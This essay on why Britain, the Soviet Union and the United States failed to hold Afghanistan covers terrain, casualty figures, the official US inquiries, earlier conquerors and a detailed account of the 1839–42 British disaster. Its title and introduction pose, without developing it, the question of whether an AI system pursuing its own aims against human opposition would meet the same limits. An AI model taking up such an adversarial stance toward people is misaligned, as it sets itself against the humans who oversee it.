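# Why Great Powers Failed to Hold Afghanistan, and Whether an AI Adversary Would Fail the Same Way

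## The three wars in outline

Afghanistan is a landlocked country in the middle of Asia, a little smaller than Texas. Three great powers have invaded it in the past two centuries: Britain in 1839, the Soviet Union in 1979 and the United States in 2001. Each quickly took Kabul, the capital, installed a government of its choice, and left without gaining lasting control. Afghanistan's resulting nickname, "graveyard of empires", is only partly deserved, because earlier conquerors held the country for long periods and Britain got much of what it wanted after a second war in 1878–80.

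The three failures have become a common example of how little superior force can achieve. They also bear on the newer question of whether an AI system pursuing its own aims against human opposition would face the same limits.

### The country and its borders

Mountains fill the centre of Afghanistan. The Hindu Kush runs from the north-east, where summits pass 7,000 metres, towards the south-west, and separates Kabul and the south from the northern plains. Snow closes many of the passes in winter. Most of the main roads form a ring around the mountains, from Kabul to Kandahar in the south, Herat in the west and Mazar-i-Sharif in the north, then back to Kabul over the Salang Pass, where Soviet engineers finished a tunnel in 1964. Two old routes lead towards the Indian subcontinent, one from Kabul through the Khyber Pass to Peshawar, the other from Kandahar to Quetta and through the Bolan Pass.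 An army in Kabul without large-scale air transport depends on a few of these roads for its supplies.

Pashtuns, the largest ethnic group, live mainly in the south and east. Persian-speaking Tajiks live in the north-east and around Herat, the mostly Shia Hazaras in the central highlands, and Uzbeks and Turkmen in the north. No government has completed a national census, so all population figures, for these groups and for the country, are estimates.

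In 1839 the Sikh kingdom of the Punjab lay between British India and Afghanistan, and it remained there until Britain annexed it in 1849. In 1893 the British diplomat Mortimer Durand agreed a frontier with the Afghan amir (ruler), Abdur Rahman. The Durand Line, about 2,600 kilometres long, runs through Pashtun country and divides families and tribes. Pakistan inherited it in 1947, and Afghan governments have disputed it ever since.

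### Winning, installing and holding

An invader can defeat a country's army by breaking or scattering its organised forces. It can install a government by putting a ruler in the palace whom at least some officials obey. It can also hold the country, which here means keeping its government and people compliant for years. All three powers did the first two within weeks or months.

Britain's war began as a quarrel over Russian influence. The East India Company, the chartered firm that governed British India, distrusted the amir Dost Mohammad Khan and decided to replace him with Shah Shuja, a former king. Its army reached Kandahar in April 1839, stormed the fortress of Ghazni in July and entered Kabul in August. Dost Mohammad surrendered the following year. By then Britain had won by any ordinary military standard, but in January 1842 Afghan fighters destroyed the Kabul garrison as it retreated.

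The Soviet case is odder because the army that Moscow had to neutralise belonged to an ally. Afghan communists had seized power in April 1978 and soon faced revolts across the country. Soviet troops flew into Kabul in late December 1979 and within about three days had killed the communist president, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with another communist, Babrak Karmal. Most Afghan units stood aside, so Moscow gained a largely intact army, but much of it then deserted.

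Human Rights Watch's *Afghans Await Justice 25 Years After War Began* (2026) dates the US war from 7 October 2001 to August 2021. The United States fought the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September. Kabul fell in five weeks, mostly to Afghan opponents of the Taliban fighting under American air cover, and Hamid Karzai took office as interim leader before the end of December. According to the *Final Report* (2025) of the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the United States initially aimed to dismantle al-Qaeda and stop the country from becoming a haven for terrorists. The mission then quickly grew into an attempt to build a state.

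That growth makes it harder to call the war a failure. Former president Joe Biden argues in his memoir *Promise Me, America*, as quoted in RadarOnline's *Joe Biden Defends Disastrous Afghanistan Withdrawal Despite Deadly Chaos* (2026), that the United States had "long ago achieved" its goals, which he gives as bringing Osama bin Laden to justice and reducing the terrorist threat to America. Someone who accepts those as the only aims can call the war a success that went on too long. But the United States clearly failed to hold Afghanistan, because the government it had paid for and armed for twenty years collapsed before the last American troops had left.

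### Four terms

An insurgency is an armed campaign by an organised group that avoids open battle and aims to outlast or replace a government. In the Panjshir valley, north-east of Kabul, the commander Ahmad Shah Massoud repeatedly pulled his men into the side valleys ahead of Soviet offensives and brought them back after the main force left. His men were part of the mujahideen, the Afghan groups that fought the Soviet army and the communist government.

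A client ruler governs with the money, arms or troops of an outside power, his patron. Shah Shuja is the clearest Afghan example. He had spent two decades in exile in India on a British pension before a British-led army returned him to Kabul. The term describes what keeps a ruler in office, however he was chosen, so it also covers Karzai and his successor Ashraf Ghani. Both won disputed elections but depended on foreign troops and on Afghan security forces for which the United States set aside nearly $90 billion, by SIGAR's count.

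A sanctuary is territory, usually across a border, where insurgents can rest, train and resupply because their enemy will not or cannot occupy it. After 2001 much of the Taliban leadership settled in and around Quetta, in Pakistan. American troops in Kandahar were a day's drive away but did not follow them across the border.

The force ratio is the number of soldiers and police on the occupier's side for every 1,000 inhabitants. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about 110,000 troops in a country of perhaps 13 or 14 million people, or roughly 8 per 1,000. The ratio should also include the Afghan government's soldiers and police, who raise it by an uncertain amount because units often had far fewer men than their official rosters listed. The population is uncertain too, since millions of Afghans fled abroad during the war. These ratios are therefore useful only for rough comparison.

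### The wars side by side

Many of the figures below are approximate, and the older ones especially so.

| | Britain, 1839–42 | Soviet Union, 1979–89 | United States, 2001–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Restore a friendly king and keep Russian influence out | Support an allied communist government against armed revolt | Dismantle al-Qaeda and deny terrorists a haven; later, build a stable democracy |
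| Peak foreign troops | About 15,000 British and Indian, plus some 6,000 recruits raised for Shah Shuja | About 110,000 | About 100,000 American; more than 130,000 with allies |
| Occupier's military deaths | Between 4,500 and 5,000, plus about 12,000 camp followers | About 14,500 to 15,000 by official counts; one higher estimate is 26,000 | More than 2,450 American; roughly 1,100 allied |
| Estimated Afghan deaths | No reliable count | Roughly 0.5 to 2 million | About 176,000 from direct violence, including some 70,000 soldiers and police |
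| Cost | £15–20 million | About 15 billion roubles up to 1986, by a CIA estimate | $763 billion on warfighting and $144.7 billion on reconstruction; above $2 trillion on wider counts |
| Client ruler | Shah Shuja | Babrak Karmal, then Mohammad Najibullah | Hamid Karzai, then Ashraf Ghani |
| What happened to him | Assassins killed him in April 1842; Dost Mohammad returned to the throne | Moscow replaced Karmal in 1986; Najibullah lost power in 1992 and the Taliban killed him in 1996 | Karzai left office in 2014; Ghani fled in August 2021 as the Taliban reached Kabul |

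Estimates differ most for Afghan deaths in the Soviet war. Nobody kept a register, so researchers relied on population estimates or interviews with refugees. The demographer Noor Ahmad Khalidi estimated about 877,000 deaths for 1978–87, a period that begins before the invasion. Marek Sliwinski, who surveyed refugees in Pakistan, estimated about 1.25 million. A figure near one million is a fair middle estimate, with a large margin of error in either direction. Soviet losses are better documented, though the official total rose gradually after the war, and some writers prefer a figure of 26,000, which they trace to Russian staff officers.

 

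Estimates of the American war's cost differ mostly because they count different things. SIGAR's figures for the period up to the withdrawal are $763 billion for warfighting and $144.7 billion for reconstruction, or about $908 billion in total. Biden's memoir, as quoted by RadarOnline, puts the cost at "more than $2trillion". Totals of that size, like those from Brown University's Costs of War project, usually add interest on war borrowing, medical care for veterans and growth in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. Both approaches are defensible, but only the smaller total is close to what the United States spent on the war and on Afghanistan itself.

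The memoir's count of 2,448 American deaths differs too little from SIGAR's to matter, but estimates of Afghan deaths differ widely. SIGAR writes of "tens of thousands" killed on all sides, which is low compared with the Costs of War total of about 176,000. Even that total excludes people who died of hunger or disease because of the war. Khaama Press' *Joe Biden* relays the same project's estimate that about 70,000 Afghan soldiers and police died. By that estimate, the government's forces lost more than 28 members for every American service member killed.

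### The official inquiries into the US war

Congress created SIGAR in 2008, and the office published its final report in December 2025 before closing on 31 January 2026. Several former senior officials told its staff that Washington's ambitions may never have been achievable. This conclusion is convenient for people who helped run the effort, but it may still be right. SIGAR's remit was reconstruction, so its work is much stronger on money and institutions than on combat or diplomacy.

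The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up in 2021, has the wider task of examining combat, reconstruction, intelligence and diplomacy from June 2001 to August 2021. *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026) announced a one-year extension, so the final report is due in August 2027. A week earlier, the commission had told Congress that drafting was under way and that its staff had conducted 381 formal interviews with 307 people (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026).

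Some of the gaps it listed are serious. It was still waiting for the early war-planning papers of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, and for presidential records on the strategic reviews of 2006 and 2009. The CIA had refused access to certain documents and offered briefings instead. The war with Iran had also delayed meetings with Pakistani officials, whose evidence is important to any account of the Taliban's sanctuary.

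The Pentagon's review is narrower and more political. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported in May that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was creating a panel to re-examine the withdrawal, including the suicide bombing at Kabul airport's Abbey Gate that killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Two earlier military investigations concluded that troops at the gate could not have prevented the bombing, and a State Department review released in 2023 criticised both the Trump and Biden administrations for giving worst-case scenarios too little senior attention, as Khaama Press' *Biden memoir says he was told Kabul would hold six months* recounts.

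Hegseth at first expected findings by mid-2026 (Olay, 2025, *Hegseth Anticipates Full Review of Kabul Airport Attack Circumstances by Mid-2026*). In April 2026 the panel's chairman, Sean Parnell, said that the main interviews were complete and promised a report "in the coming months" (*Statement from Chairman of the Afghanistan Withdrawal Special Review Panel Sean Parnell*). By late August he was describing newly found classified documents and gave no completion date (Olay, 2026, *Review Panel Continues Its Mission as Pentagon Marks Fifth Anniversary*).

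The *Washington Post* then reported on 19 October that the findings might come out before the congressional elections of 3 November, but that the timing was undecided. The Iranian news agency ABNA relayed the story in *حسابکشی از ژنرالهای آمریکایی در آستانه انتخابات*. No published findings had come to light by mid-November. When Khaama Press checked Biden's memoir against the official record on 17 November, it used the older reviews and cited nothing from the panel. The panel therefore appears not to have reported, though this is inferred from the lack of published findings, not from a Pentagon statement. Any findings will need careful reading because the panel works at the direction of President Trump, whose first administration signed the 2020 withdrawal agreement with the Taliban.

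## The conquerors who did hold Afghanistan

The phrase "graveyard of empires" seems to date only from the autumn of 2001, though people often treat it as old wisdom. Hainy-Khaleeli, in *Why we need to stop calling Afghanistan "The Graveyard of Empires"*, found no published English use before a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Milton Bearden, the CIA's station chief in Pakistan from 1986 to 1989. Bearden wrote the essay before the American invasion, as Harper's noted in *Graveyard of Empires* (2008), and twenty years later, in *After Afghanistan*, he took credit for launching the nickname. The phrase may have circulated in speech earlier. Dawn's *Smokers' Corner* (2025) plausibly suggests that it grew out of propaganda for the mujahideen in the 1980s, but gives no example.

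*Afghanistan, Graveyard of Empires* (Bearden, 2001) was a warning about tactics. Bearden advised against allying with the Northern Alliance, the mainly Tajik and Uzbek opponents of the Taliban, because he thought replacing the Taliban with them was "close to impossible". The Northern Alliance took Kabul within weeks. Bearden also predicted that such an alliance would start a civil war lasting until the United States "simply gave up", and he has a much better claim to have been right about that.

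By 2009 the phrase was in the title of *In the Graveyard of Empires*, Seth Jones's history of the American war. On 16 August 2021, the day after the Taliban entered Kabul, President Biden used it to defend the withdrawal. In *Remarks on Situation in Afghanistan*, Biden (2021) argued that "no amount of military force" could have produced a stable and united country, and that the collapse could as easily have come five years earlier or fifteen years later. If nobody could have succeeded, no particular decision caused the failure. Hainy-Khaleeli calls this argument self-serving, which is a little harsh, since Biden had opposed the 2009 troop increase. But Biden also blamed Afghan leaders and soldiers for refusing to fight, and it is difficult to hold them responsible for the outcome if it was inevitable.

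### What the earlier rulers held

*Centralization/Decentralization in the Dynamics of Afghan History*, by the anthropologist Thomas Barfield (2012), lists the powers that ruled the territory of today's Afghanistan before the mid-nineteenth century. Nearly all had dynasties of foreign origin. The main ones appear below, with approximate dates.

| Rulers | Period | What they held |
|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persians | 6th century to 330 BCE | The main regions, as provinces of the Persian empire |
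| Alexander and the Greco-Bactrian kings | 330 to about 100 BCE | Alexander garrisoned the main regions; from about 245 BCE an independent Greek kingdom ruled the north and, at times, lands south of the Hindu Kush |
| Kushans | 1st to 3rd centuries CE | Much of Afghanistan and northern India, with a capital at Bagram, near Kabul |
| Mongols | 1221 to the mid-14th century | Most of the region, with a local vassal dynasty at Herat |
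| Timurids | 1370 to 1507 | The main cities, with Herat as a capital |
| Mughals | 1504 to 1738 | Kabul and the east; Kandahar at intervals |
| Safavids of Iran | Early 16th to early 18th century | Herat and the west; Kandahar for much of the period |

Bearden writes that all of these rulers "eventually ran into trouble", and most did. An archer wounded Alexander in the Konar valley in 327 BCE, and the Mughals had to bargain with the Pashtun tribes along their roads. But a ruler can run into trouble and still hold a country. According to the ancient historian Arrian, Alexander left more than 13,000 men in the north when he marched on to India. In 2021 Bearden went further and wrote that Alexander, Genghis Khan, Tamerlane and Babur "all eventually gave up on Afghanistan". This is especially wrong of Babur, who took Kabul in 1504, used it as his base for founding the Mughal empire in India,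 and asked to be buried there. His tomb still stands in the city, which his descendants held for two centuries after his death.

It is less clear how closely these cases resemble a modern occupation. The Kushans and Timurids moved in and governed from Afghan cities, so they were foreign more by ancestry than by position, and modern borders mean little for them because those borders were drawn centuries later. The closest parallels to Britain are the Safavids and the later Mughals, who ruled from distant capitals. Both used Pashtun leaders as client governors, and for long periods each had more to fear from the other than from the local population. In 1638 the Safavid garrison of Kandahar surrendered the city to a Mughal army, and eleven years later the Safavids took it back.

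### Barfield's explanation

Barfield argues that these states succeeded partly because most of the taxable wealth was in four regions: Herat, Kandahar, Kabul and Balkh, near today's Mazar-i-Sharif. Each had irrigated plains and a dominant city, and together they had the only dense populations. A conqueror who took these cities and the trade routes controlled nearly everything that could pay for an army, and he governed them directly through his own officials.

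The mountains and deserts were rarely worth the cost of governing, so conquerors relied on indirect rule there. This means control through a local ruler who keeps internal power in exchange for obedience on matters the conqueror chooses. Conquerors gave the hill peoples access to trade and occasionally sent a punitive expedition. Barfield compares the result to Swiss cheese, with the state ruling the cheese and ignoring the holes. The Hazaras and many Pashtuns near the present Pakistani border can truthfully say that they often escaped conquest, but the emperors who claimed their land did not regard this as a failure.

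Who did the fighting also mattered. Barfield's *What History Can Teach Us about Contemporary Afghanistan* describes struggles for power before the nineteenth century as contests among rival elites, who neither needed nor wanted the rural population to take part. Most people accepted whoever won, since the usual alternative to a ruler was disorder. The winner displaced or absorbed the old elite but left social and economic relations unchanged. From the late tenth century, dynasties of Turkic or Mongol origin ruled this way almost continuously for about seven hundred years, with Turkic soldiers and Persian-speaking administrators. Ahmad Shah Durrani, the Pashtun who founded the Afghan kingdom in 1747, kept much of the system.

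Britain broke this pattern after 1839. It set out to reform taxes and the army under its own officials, and rural Afghans took up arms in a struggle over the state for the first time. They stopped fighting soon after the foreign troops left. Later wars repeated the process on a larger scale, and people who had fought for the country began to expect a say in who governed it. Barfield concluded in his 2010 book that with each mobilisation "the restoration of state authority became harder and harder" (quoted in The American Interest, 2011). The Soviet war took this process furthest because the resistance crossed ethnic lines and foreign governments supplied all sides. Afghan rulers suffered from this as well as foreigners. In *Afghanistan*, a 2010 interview with Harper's, Barfield observed that every Afghan ruler since 1901 had been assassinated or ended up in exile.

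Barfield's statement that Afghanistan had no insurgencies before 1841 is too strong if it covers the borderlands. Pashtun tribes there destroyed a Mughal army near the Khyber Pass in 1672, and the emperor Aurangzeb bought peace partly with subsidies. Barfield's narrower claim, that no Afghan government faced an insurgency before the British invaded, is easier to defend. In his MERIP review, *Thomas Barfield, Afghanistan* (2010), the historian B. D. Hopkins objects that the cheese comparison oversimplifies because Afghans themselves held competing ideas of what the state should control.

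A bigger difficulty is that the damage was sometimes reversible. Abdur Rahman, who took the throne in 1880, crushed his internal rivals with the help of British money and arms. After a civil war in 1929, the Musahiban dynasty gave the country about 50 years of peace, which Barfield attributes to its policy of asking very little of the countryside. An armed rural population made Afghanistan harder to govern, but a ruler with enough outside support or modest enough demands could still govern it.

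Bret Devereaux (2021), in *Fireside Friday*, offers a different explanation, that Afghanistan became less worth holding. It once lay beside Asia's main overland trade route. After the Portuguese entered the Indian Ocean around 1500, more of that trade went by sea, and a landlocked, mountainous country had less to offer a conqueror. Even moderate resistance was then enough to make foreign powers leave. The Mughals and Safavids kept fighting over Kandahar for another century and a half, which is hard to square with this timing. Still, the argument fits well with Barfield's account of why staying became harder, because it adds a reason why foreign powers had so little to gain by staying.

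### The case for the phrase since 1839

The phrase is easier to defend if it applies only to the modern period. No foreign power since 1839 has kept a garrison in Afghanistan for twenty years. Britain's two nineteenth-century occupations lasted about three and a half and two and a half years, the Soviet one nine, and the American one almost twenty. In *Curse of the Khyber Pass*, Bearden describes the pattern as "easy conquest followed by unyielding rebellion", which fairly summarizes at least the first British war and the Soviet one. A defender of the phrase can accept that the Kushans held Afghanistan and reply that they never faced villagers with rifles and a foreign supplier. Barfield partly agrees. He calls Afghanistan a graveyard for one kind of colonial policy, the attempt to rule the country directly and transform it.

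Four occupations, two of them by the same power, are still a small sample from which to infer a permanent property of a country. Besides fighting in Afghanistan, these invaders also all had a home to return to, whereas Babur had lost his own kingdom in Central Asia and had strong reasons to stay.

The word "empires" in "graveyard of empires" is hard to defend. After its defeat in 1842, Britain sent an army back to Kabul, went on to annex the Punjab and ruled India until 1947. The United States remained a great power after its client government fell in 2021. The best example of an empire that Afghans did bring down is the Safavid empire, which people who use the phrase seldom mention. Pashtuns in Kandahar overthrew their Safavid governor in 1709, and in 1722 their army captured Isfahan, the Safavid capital. But the Safavid state was already weak when its former province conquered it, and its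 fall had little to do with the strain of occupying Afghanistan.

### The Soviet collapse

Only the Soviet Union fell soon after leaving Afghanistan, so the claim that the country kills empires depends heavily on this case. The last Soviet troops crossed the border on 15 February 1989. Bearden points out that Hungary opened its border with Austria that May, the Polish opposition won an election in June, and the Berlin Wall came down in November. He thinks Hungary acted because its government had correctly concluded that Moscow would not intervene. This explanation is reasonable, because an army that had just left one communist ally after nine years of war was less likely to march into another, and the war had also damaged its reputation at home.

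Barfield regards the failure in Afghanistan as a symptom of Soviet problems. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, saw ending the war as a way to free himself to deal with those problems, and his reluctance to use force abroad could explain both the withdrawal and the restraint in Eastern Europe. The war's cost was also fairly small. The CIA's estimate works out at about 2 billion roubles a year, a few per cent of what the agency thought Moscow was spending on defence. Najibullah, the Soviet client in Kabul, outlasted the Soviet Union by some months and fell after its aid had stopped, so the order of events does not fit a simple story of defeat followed by collapse.

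The war probably made the Soviet government weaker and more cautious at a bad moment. But the Soviet Union would probably still have faced economic decline and its republics' demands for independence without the war.

### Terrain and national character

The Mughals took Kabul in 1504 and held it for more than two centuries, while the Soviet army, which arrived in 1979, held it for nine years. Terrain alone does not explain the difference, because the Hindu Kush was the same in both periods.

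Explanations based on national character have the same problem and weaker evidence. HistoryNet (2021) retells a popular story in which an Afghan elder told a British envoy in 1809 that his people would "never be content with a master". This was one man's answer to a foreigner recommending strong central government. Barfield adds that Afghan rulers encouraged their people's fierce reputation to deter invaders and to get foreign aid in return for keeping order. Despite the elder's claim, Afghans lived under one royal dynasty, with many quarrels inside it, from 1747 to 1978.

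Central Asia is a useful comparison. Tajiks and Uzbeks live on both sides of Afghanistan's northern border, and Soviet Tajikistan was more mountainous than Afghanistan. Moscow faced a long rebellion in Central Asia too, but defeated it and then rebuilt the region's economy and society. Barfield thinks the same was theoretically possible in Afghanistan, but would have required more than either Britain or Russia was willing to commit.

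Terrain still matters. The British diplomat Rodric Braithwaite, whose history of the war Dawn cites, describes a Soviet army in control of the cities and main infrastructure while the mujahideen held the countryside. That division of territory looks rather like Mughal rule. But most of the hill peoples under the Mughals had no plan to replace the government in Kabul, whereas the mujahideen did, and they had foreign weapons to pursue it. Mountains cause a ruler little trouble while he and the people living there leave each other alone. Once either side stops doing so, he has to move and supply troops there, and the terrain becomes a serious disadvantage.

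## How Britain lost its garrison in Kabul, 1839–42

### Why Britain replaced Dost Mohammad

Dost Mohammad wanted an ally who would help him recover Peshawar, which the Sikhs had taken in 1834. The East India Company was already allied with the Sikh ruler, Ranjit Singh, and would not press him to return the city. Because the British offered him so little, Dost Mohammad received a Russian envoy. Meanwhile, a Persian army was besieging Herat with Russian encouragement, and British officials feared that Russia would soon have influence over both Persia and Afghanistan.

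Those officials disagreed about the remedy. Alexander Burnes, the Company's agent in Kabul, admired Dost Mohammad and wanted a treaty with him. Claude Wade, who managed relations with the Sikhs, preferred the exiled Shah Shuja. According to William Dalrymple's *Return of a King*, Lord Auckland's chief adviser, William Macnaghten, taught the governor-general to see Dost Mohammad as an enemy. The Persians gave up the siege in September 1838, before the army had marched, which removed the most urgent reason for a war. Auckland went ahead anyway, announcing in October that British troops would leave once Shuja was secure on his throne.

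The main army took a long route down the Indus and through the Bolan Pass, because Ranjit Singh would not let it cross the Punjab. Wade led a smaller force through the Khyber. John William Kaye, in *History of the War in Afghanistan*, the standard Victorian account, gives this force much of the credit for the easy victory. Dost Mohammad thought the Khyber was the greater danger and kept his son Akbar Khan there, with troops he needed against the main army.

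Wade also promised large bribes to Mir Masjidi and Mir Haji, two religious leaders from Kohistan, the hill country north of Kabul, and they led their followers against Dost Mohammad. A year later none of the money had arrived, and the brothers rebelled. Mir Masjidi was about to give himself up when British troops attacked his fort and, in Dalrymple's account, massacred his family. Both brothers joined the 1841 uprising.

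### A king who could not be left alone

Auckland first planned to leave five or six regiments in Afghanistan. By October 1839 Macnaghten, now the British envoy in Kabul, had persuaded the army to leave most of its Bengal troops. Shuja had his palace back, but Kaye writes that his throne still needed "a quickset [hedge] of British bayonets".

Macnaghten described the difficulty well in a letter of September 1841. He wrote that Shuja, left to himself, would have secured his power by Afghan methods. The British had made him use European methods, so all his enemies remained in place and were harmless only while British troops stayed. They had also "effectually prevented his forming a party for himself". Macnaghten concluded that Britain must remain for some years, until the present generation of troublemakers had gone. He did not explain why Shuja would find it easier to hold power then if the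 British kept him from building a following.

The British were meanwhile taking over the parts of government that chiefs cared about most. Afghan kings had traditionally raised cavalry through the chiefs, who received revenue or tax relief in return for bringing horsemen. Malcolm Yapp, in *The Revolutions of 1841–2 in Afghanistan* (1964), argues that British military reforms seriously threatened the chiefs' position. Florentia Sale, the wife of General Robert Sale, observed at the time in *A Journal of the Disasters in Affghanistan, 1841-2* that the chiefs' men now served in corps under British officers, "to whom they owed no affection". Around Kandahar, Shuja's sons governed in name, but the revenue officials answered to a British political agent. Aminullah Khan of Logar, an old supporter of Shuja's family, became one of the two main leaders of the revolt after losing his lands for refusing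 to pay higher taxes.

Prices were rising too, because thousands of soldiers and their followers were buying food, fodder and cloth in a small economy. Yapp finds plenty of evidence of inflation in the reports of officers trying to equip new regiments. Officials raised the official value of grain by 50 to 100 per cent and tried to make people entitled to payment in grain take cash instead.

### The cut in the Ghilzai payments

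Supporting Shuja cost the Indian treasury at least £1.25 million a year. On the last day of 1840 the Secret Committee, which directed the Company's political business from London, told Auckland to choose between a considerably larger army in Afghanistan and "a frank confession of complete failure". It saw no safe alternative, but in March 1841 Auckland and the civilians on his council chose a middle course. They decided to stay without a large reinforcement and to raise a loan at five per cent. When Macnaghten heard of the loan, he supposed it was for the war in China.

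That summer a Conservative government hostile to the venture was about to take office in London. Macnaghten promised to bring his costs down to 3 million rupees a year, or about £300,000, and began by cutting the subsidies, the regular payments to chiefs for their obedience and safe passage through their land. The most important subsidies went to the Eastern Ghilzais, Pashtun tribes who lived along the road from Kabul to Jalalabad, the garrison's shortest link with India. Every king had paid them to keep that road open.

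Lady Sale puts the disputed sum at 40,000 rupees, or about £4,000, and says the Company had never paid it. The chiefs deducted the money from revenue they owed to Shuja, in return for controlling lesser chiefs and making them pay their rents, so the cut saved Calcutta nothing. The usual account is that the payment fell from 80,000 to 40,000 rupees a year, but Abdulkarim, in *Afghan Bribes Reduced*, gives the same figures as monthly sums, without citing a source. If the disputed sum was annual, it was about a third of one per cent of the cost of the occupation, and even if it was monthly, it was less than 4 per cent.

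Macnaghten also cut payments to the Kohistanis, to chiefs in Kabul and even to the Qizilbash, a Shia community of Persian descent that was usually friendly to the British. The Ghilzais acted first. Around the start of October they left Kabul, occupied the passes, plundered a valuable caravan and cut the road to India.

Macnaghten was not much alarmed. He was about to leave to become governor of Bombay, and he thought the timing convenient because General Sale's brigade was going home by the same road and could clear it on the way. The brigade fought its way into the first pass on 12 October, and a bullet broke a bone in Sale's leg. The next day Lady Sale noted that, with so many troops gone, the British would be "entirely without the means of defence" if there were a rising in Kabul.

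George Macgregor, the political officer with the brigade, admitted that the cuts had been harsh and unjust, and he agreed to restore the payments. The chiefs also took 10,000 rupees to call out a militia but never did so. Attacks on the column continued, and beyond Jagdalak it lost about a hundred men killed and wounded in one day. By the end of October the British had given up the whole saving, but the road was still dangerous and a brigade was stuck on the far side of it.

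### The rising in Kabul

On the night of 1 November a group of chiefs met in the city and agreed to attack Burnes's house. Abdullah Khan Achakzai, who had a personal grudge against Burnes, proposed the attack. Dalrymple writes that Burnes had seduced Abdullah Khan's mistress, and Kaye writes that Burnes had called him a dog and threatened to have his ears cut off. Both may be true. Kaye, who had little sympathy for the Afghan chiefs, thought that British officers' affairs with the women of Kabul had done much to cause the revolt.

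The next morning, a crowd killed Burnes, his brother and another officer. It also looted 170,000 rupees of public money from the treasury next door, more than four times the sum at issue with the Ghilzais. The chiefs who had planned the attack did not dare to take part in person, because they expected the British to punish it quickly.

Only Shuja made a real attempt to do so. He sent one of his regiments into the streets from the Bala Hissar, the fortress above the city, and about 200 of its men were killed or wounded. A British force outside Kabul stood ready to march, but at ten in the morning Macnaghten's secretary sent it a note saying that all was quiet and it need not come. The force reached the fortress later, in time only to cover the survivors' retreat. Meanwhile, several chiefs had gone to another British officer, Captain Trevor, to offer help. Zaman Khan, a nephew of Dost Mohammad,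 sent one of his children as a hostage. No troops came from the British camp, so Trevor sent the boy back and escaped with his family. Within days the rebels had made Zaman Khan their amir.

Most of the British troops lived in a cantonment, a walled camp on low ground outside the city. The camp was nearly a mile long, hills and small forts overlooked it on every side, and a horseman could ride over its ramparts. Two successive engineers had argued for keeping the army in the Bala Hissar, but the barracks there went to Shuja's harem. Most of the food was in a separate fort about 300 yards from the camp. The rebels soon occupied an empty fort and a walled garden that commanded the route between the camp and its food.

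The commander, General William Elphinstone, was in his late fifties and crippled by gout, and he had last seen action at Waterloo. On 4 November the young officer holding the food store with fifty men reported that he could not last without reinforcements. Elphinstone sent troops to help him abandon it. When the two supply officers pointed out that the camp had food for only about two days, Elphinstone promised to reinforce the store instead. They had to ask again that evening. No help arrived, the garrison left the store the next day, and looters carried off the grain.

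Lady Sale describes councils of war at which young officers argued for most of the night while Brigadier John Shelton, the second-in-command, lay on the floor, asleep or pretending to be. Shelton wanted to retreat to India. He rejected a move to the Bala Hissar, a mile and a half away, because the troops would have had to fight their way there. Lady Sale reasonably asked how an army that could not manage that would manage a week's march to Jalalabad.

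### Macnaghten's two bargains

The last serious British attack failed on the hills above the camp on 23 November. Abdullah Khan died in the battle, but two days later Akbar Khan reached Kabul and took over leadership of the revolt. On 11 December Macnaghten agreed with the chiefs that the British would leave Afghanistan and let Dost Mohammad return, and that the chiefs would provide food and safe passage.

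After coming to terms with the chiefs, Macnaghten kept looking for a better deal. Yapp cites his instructions to Mohan Lal, his agent in the city, on the need to appear hostile to Shuja in public. Macnaghten was also offering money to the chiefs' rivals. On 22 December Akbar secretly proposed that the British stay until spring and that Shuja remain king, with Akbar as his chief minister. The British would also pay Akbar a large sum. Macnaghten accepted in writing, which gave Akbar proof to show the other chiefs that the envoy was cheating them. Akbar killed Macnaghten when they met beside the Kabul river the next day.

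In Macnaghten's defence, he had little food, a general who wanted to surrender and good reason to doubt the chiefs' promises. Trying to divide the chiefs was sensible, but he had no force left to protect himself if they found out, and the secret deal gave them a genuine grievance when his successors had to negotiate with them. His successors gave up most of their guns and several hostages in return for another promise of safe passage.

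### The retreat

The garrison marched out on 6 January 1842 into deep snow. It had about 4,500 soldiers, some 700 of them European and the rest mostly Indian. About 12,000 camp followers went with them, including servants, drivers, traders and the soldiers' families. The promised escort did not appear. The column covered only five or six miles on the first day, and many people froze to death that night or lost the use of their hands and feet.

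Perhaps 3,000 people died on 8 January in the Khurd Kabul pass, where Ghilzais fired on the column from the heights. Akbar followed the march, offering protection and asking for more hostages. He took charge of the British women and children and some of the husbands, and later detained Elphinstone and Shelton when they came to negotiate. It is uncertain whether Akbar could have stopped the killing. His father-in-law, Mohammad Shah Khan Ghilzai, directed much of it. Mohammad Shah was one of the chiefs who had joined the revolt after Macnaghten cut the subsidies.

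On the night of 12 January, a barricade at Jagdalak trapped most of those still alive. About 20 officers and 45 British soldiers got through and made a last stand the next morning on a hill at Gandamak, where the Afghans killed all but a few. That afternoon William Brydon, an army surgeon, rode wounded into Jalalabad, which General Sale's brigade had occupied in November.

Brydon was the only European to complete the march without falling into Afghan hands. He became famous as the only survivor, partly because of Elizabeth Butler's 1879 painting of his arrival, but about a hundred British men, women and children, including Lady Sale, lived to go home after being held as Akbar's prisoners or as hostages. Some Indian soldiers and followers reached Jalalabad in the following days. Others survived as slaves or beggars, and the army that returned in the autumn found perhaps 2,000 of them. The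 usual death toll for the retreat, 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 followers, is too high because it counts everyone who set out.

### The return to Kabul

The British garrison at Ghazni surrendered in March, but the garrisons at Jalalabad and Kandahar held out. In April Sale's troops defeated Akbar outside Jalalabad, and a relief army under General George Pollock fought its way through the Khyber Pass, sending infantry along the heights on both sides before the main column entered.

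Auckland's successor, Lord Ellenborough, wanted both forces back in India as soon as possible. In July he let the generals take revenge first, by allowing General William Nott to withdraw from Kandahar by way of Kabul, some 300 miles out of his way. Pollock beat Akbar at Tezin on 13 September, in the same passes where the garrison had died, and entered Kabul two days later. Nott arrived soon afterwards. The prisoners had already bribed their jailer at Bamiyan and were on their way back when a rescue party met them.

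British troops then blew up Kabul's Great Bazaar, the covered market that was the centre of its trade. Kaye also records the plundering of the city, and another force sacked the town of Istalif, to the north. Many of the people who lost their shops had taken no part in the revolt. The army left on 12 October. Shuja was already dead, and his son Fatteh Jang abdicated when he learned the British would not stay to protect him. A younger brother then ruled for less than a month. Dost Mohammad, whom the British had released, was ruling in Kabul again by the spring of 1843.

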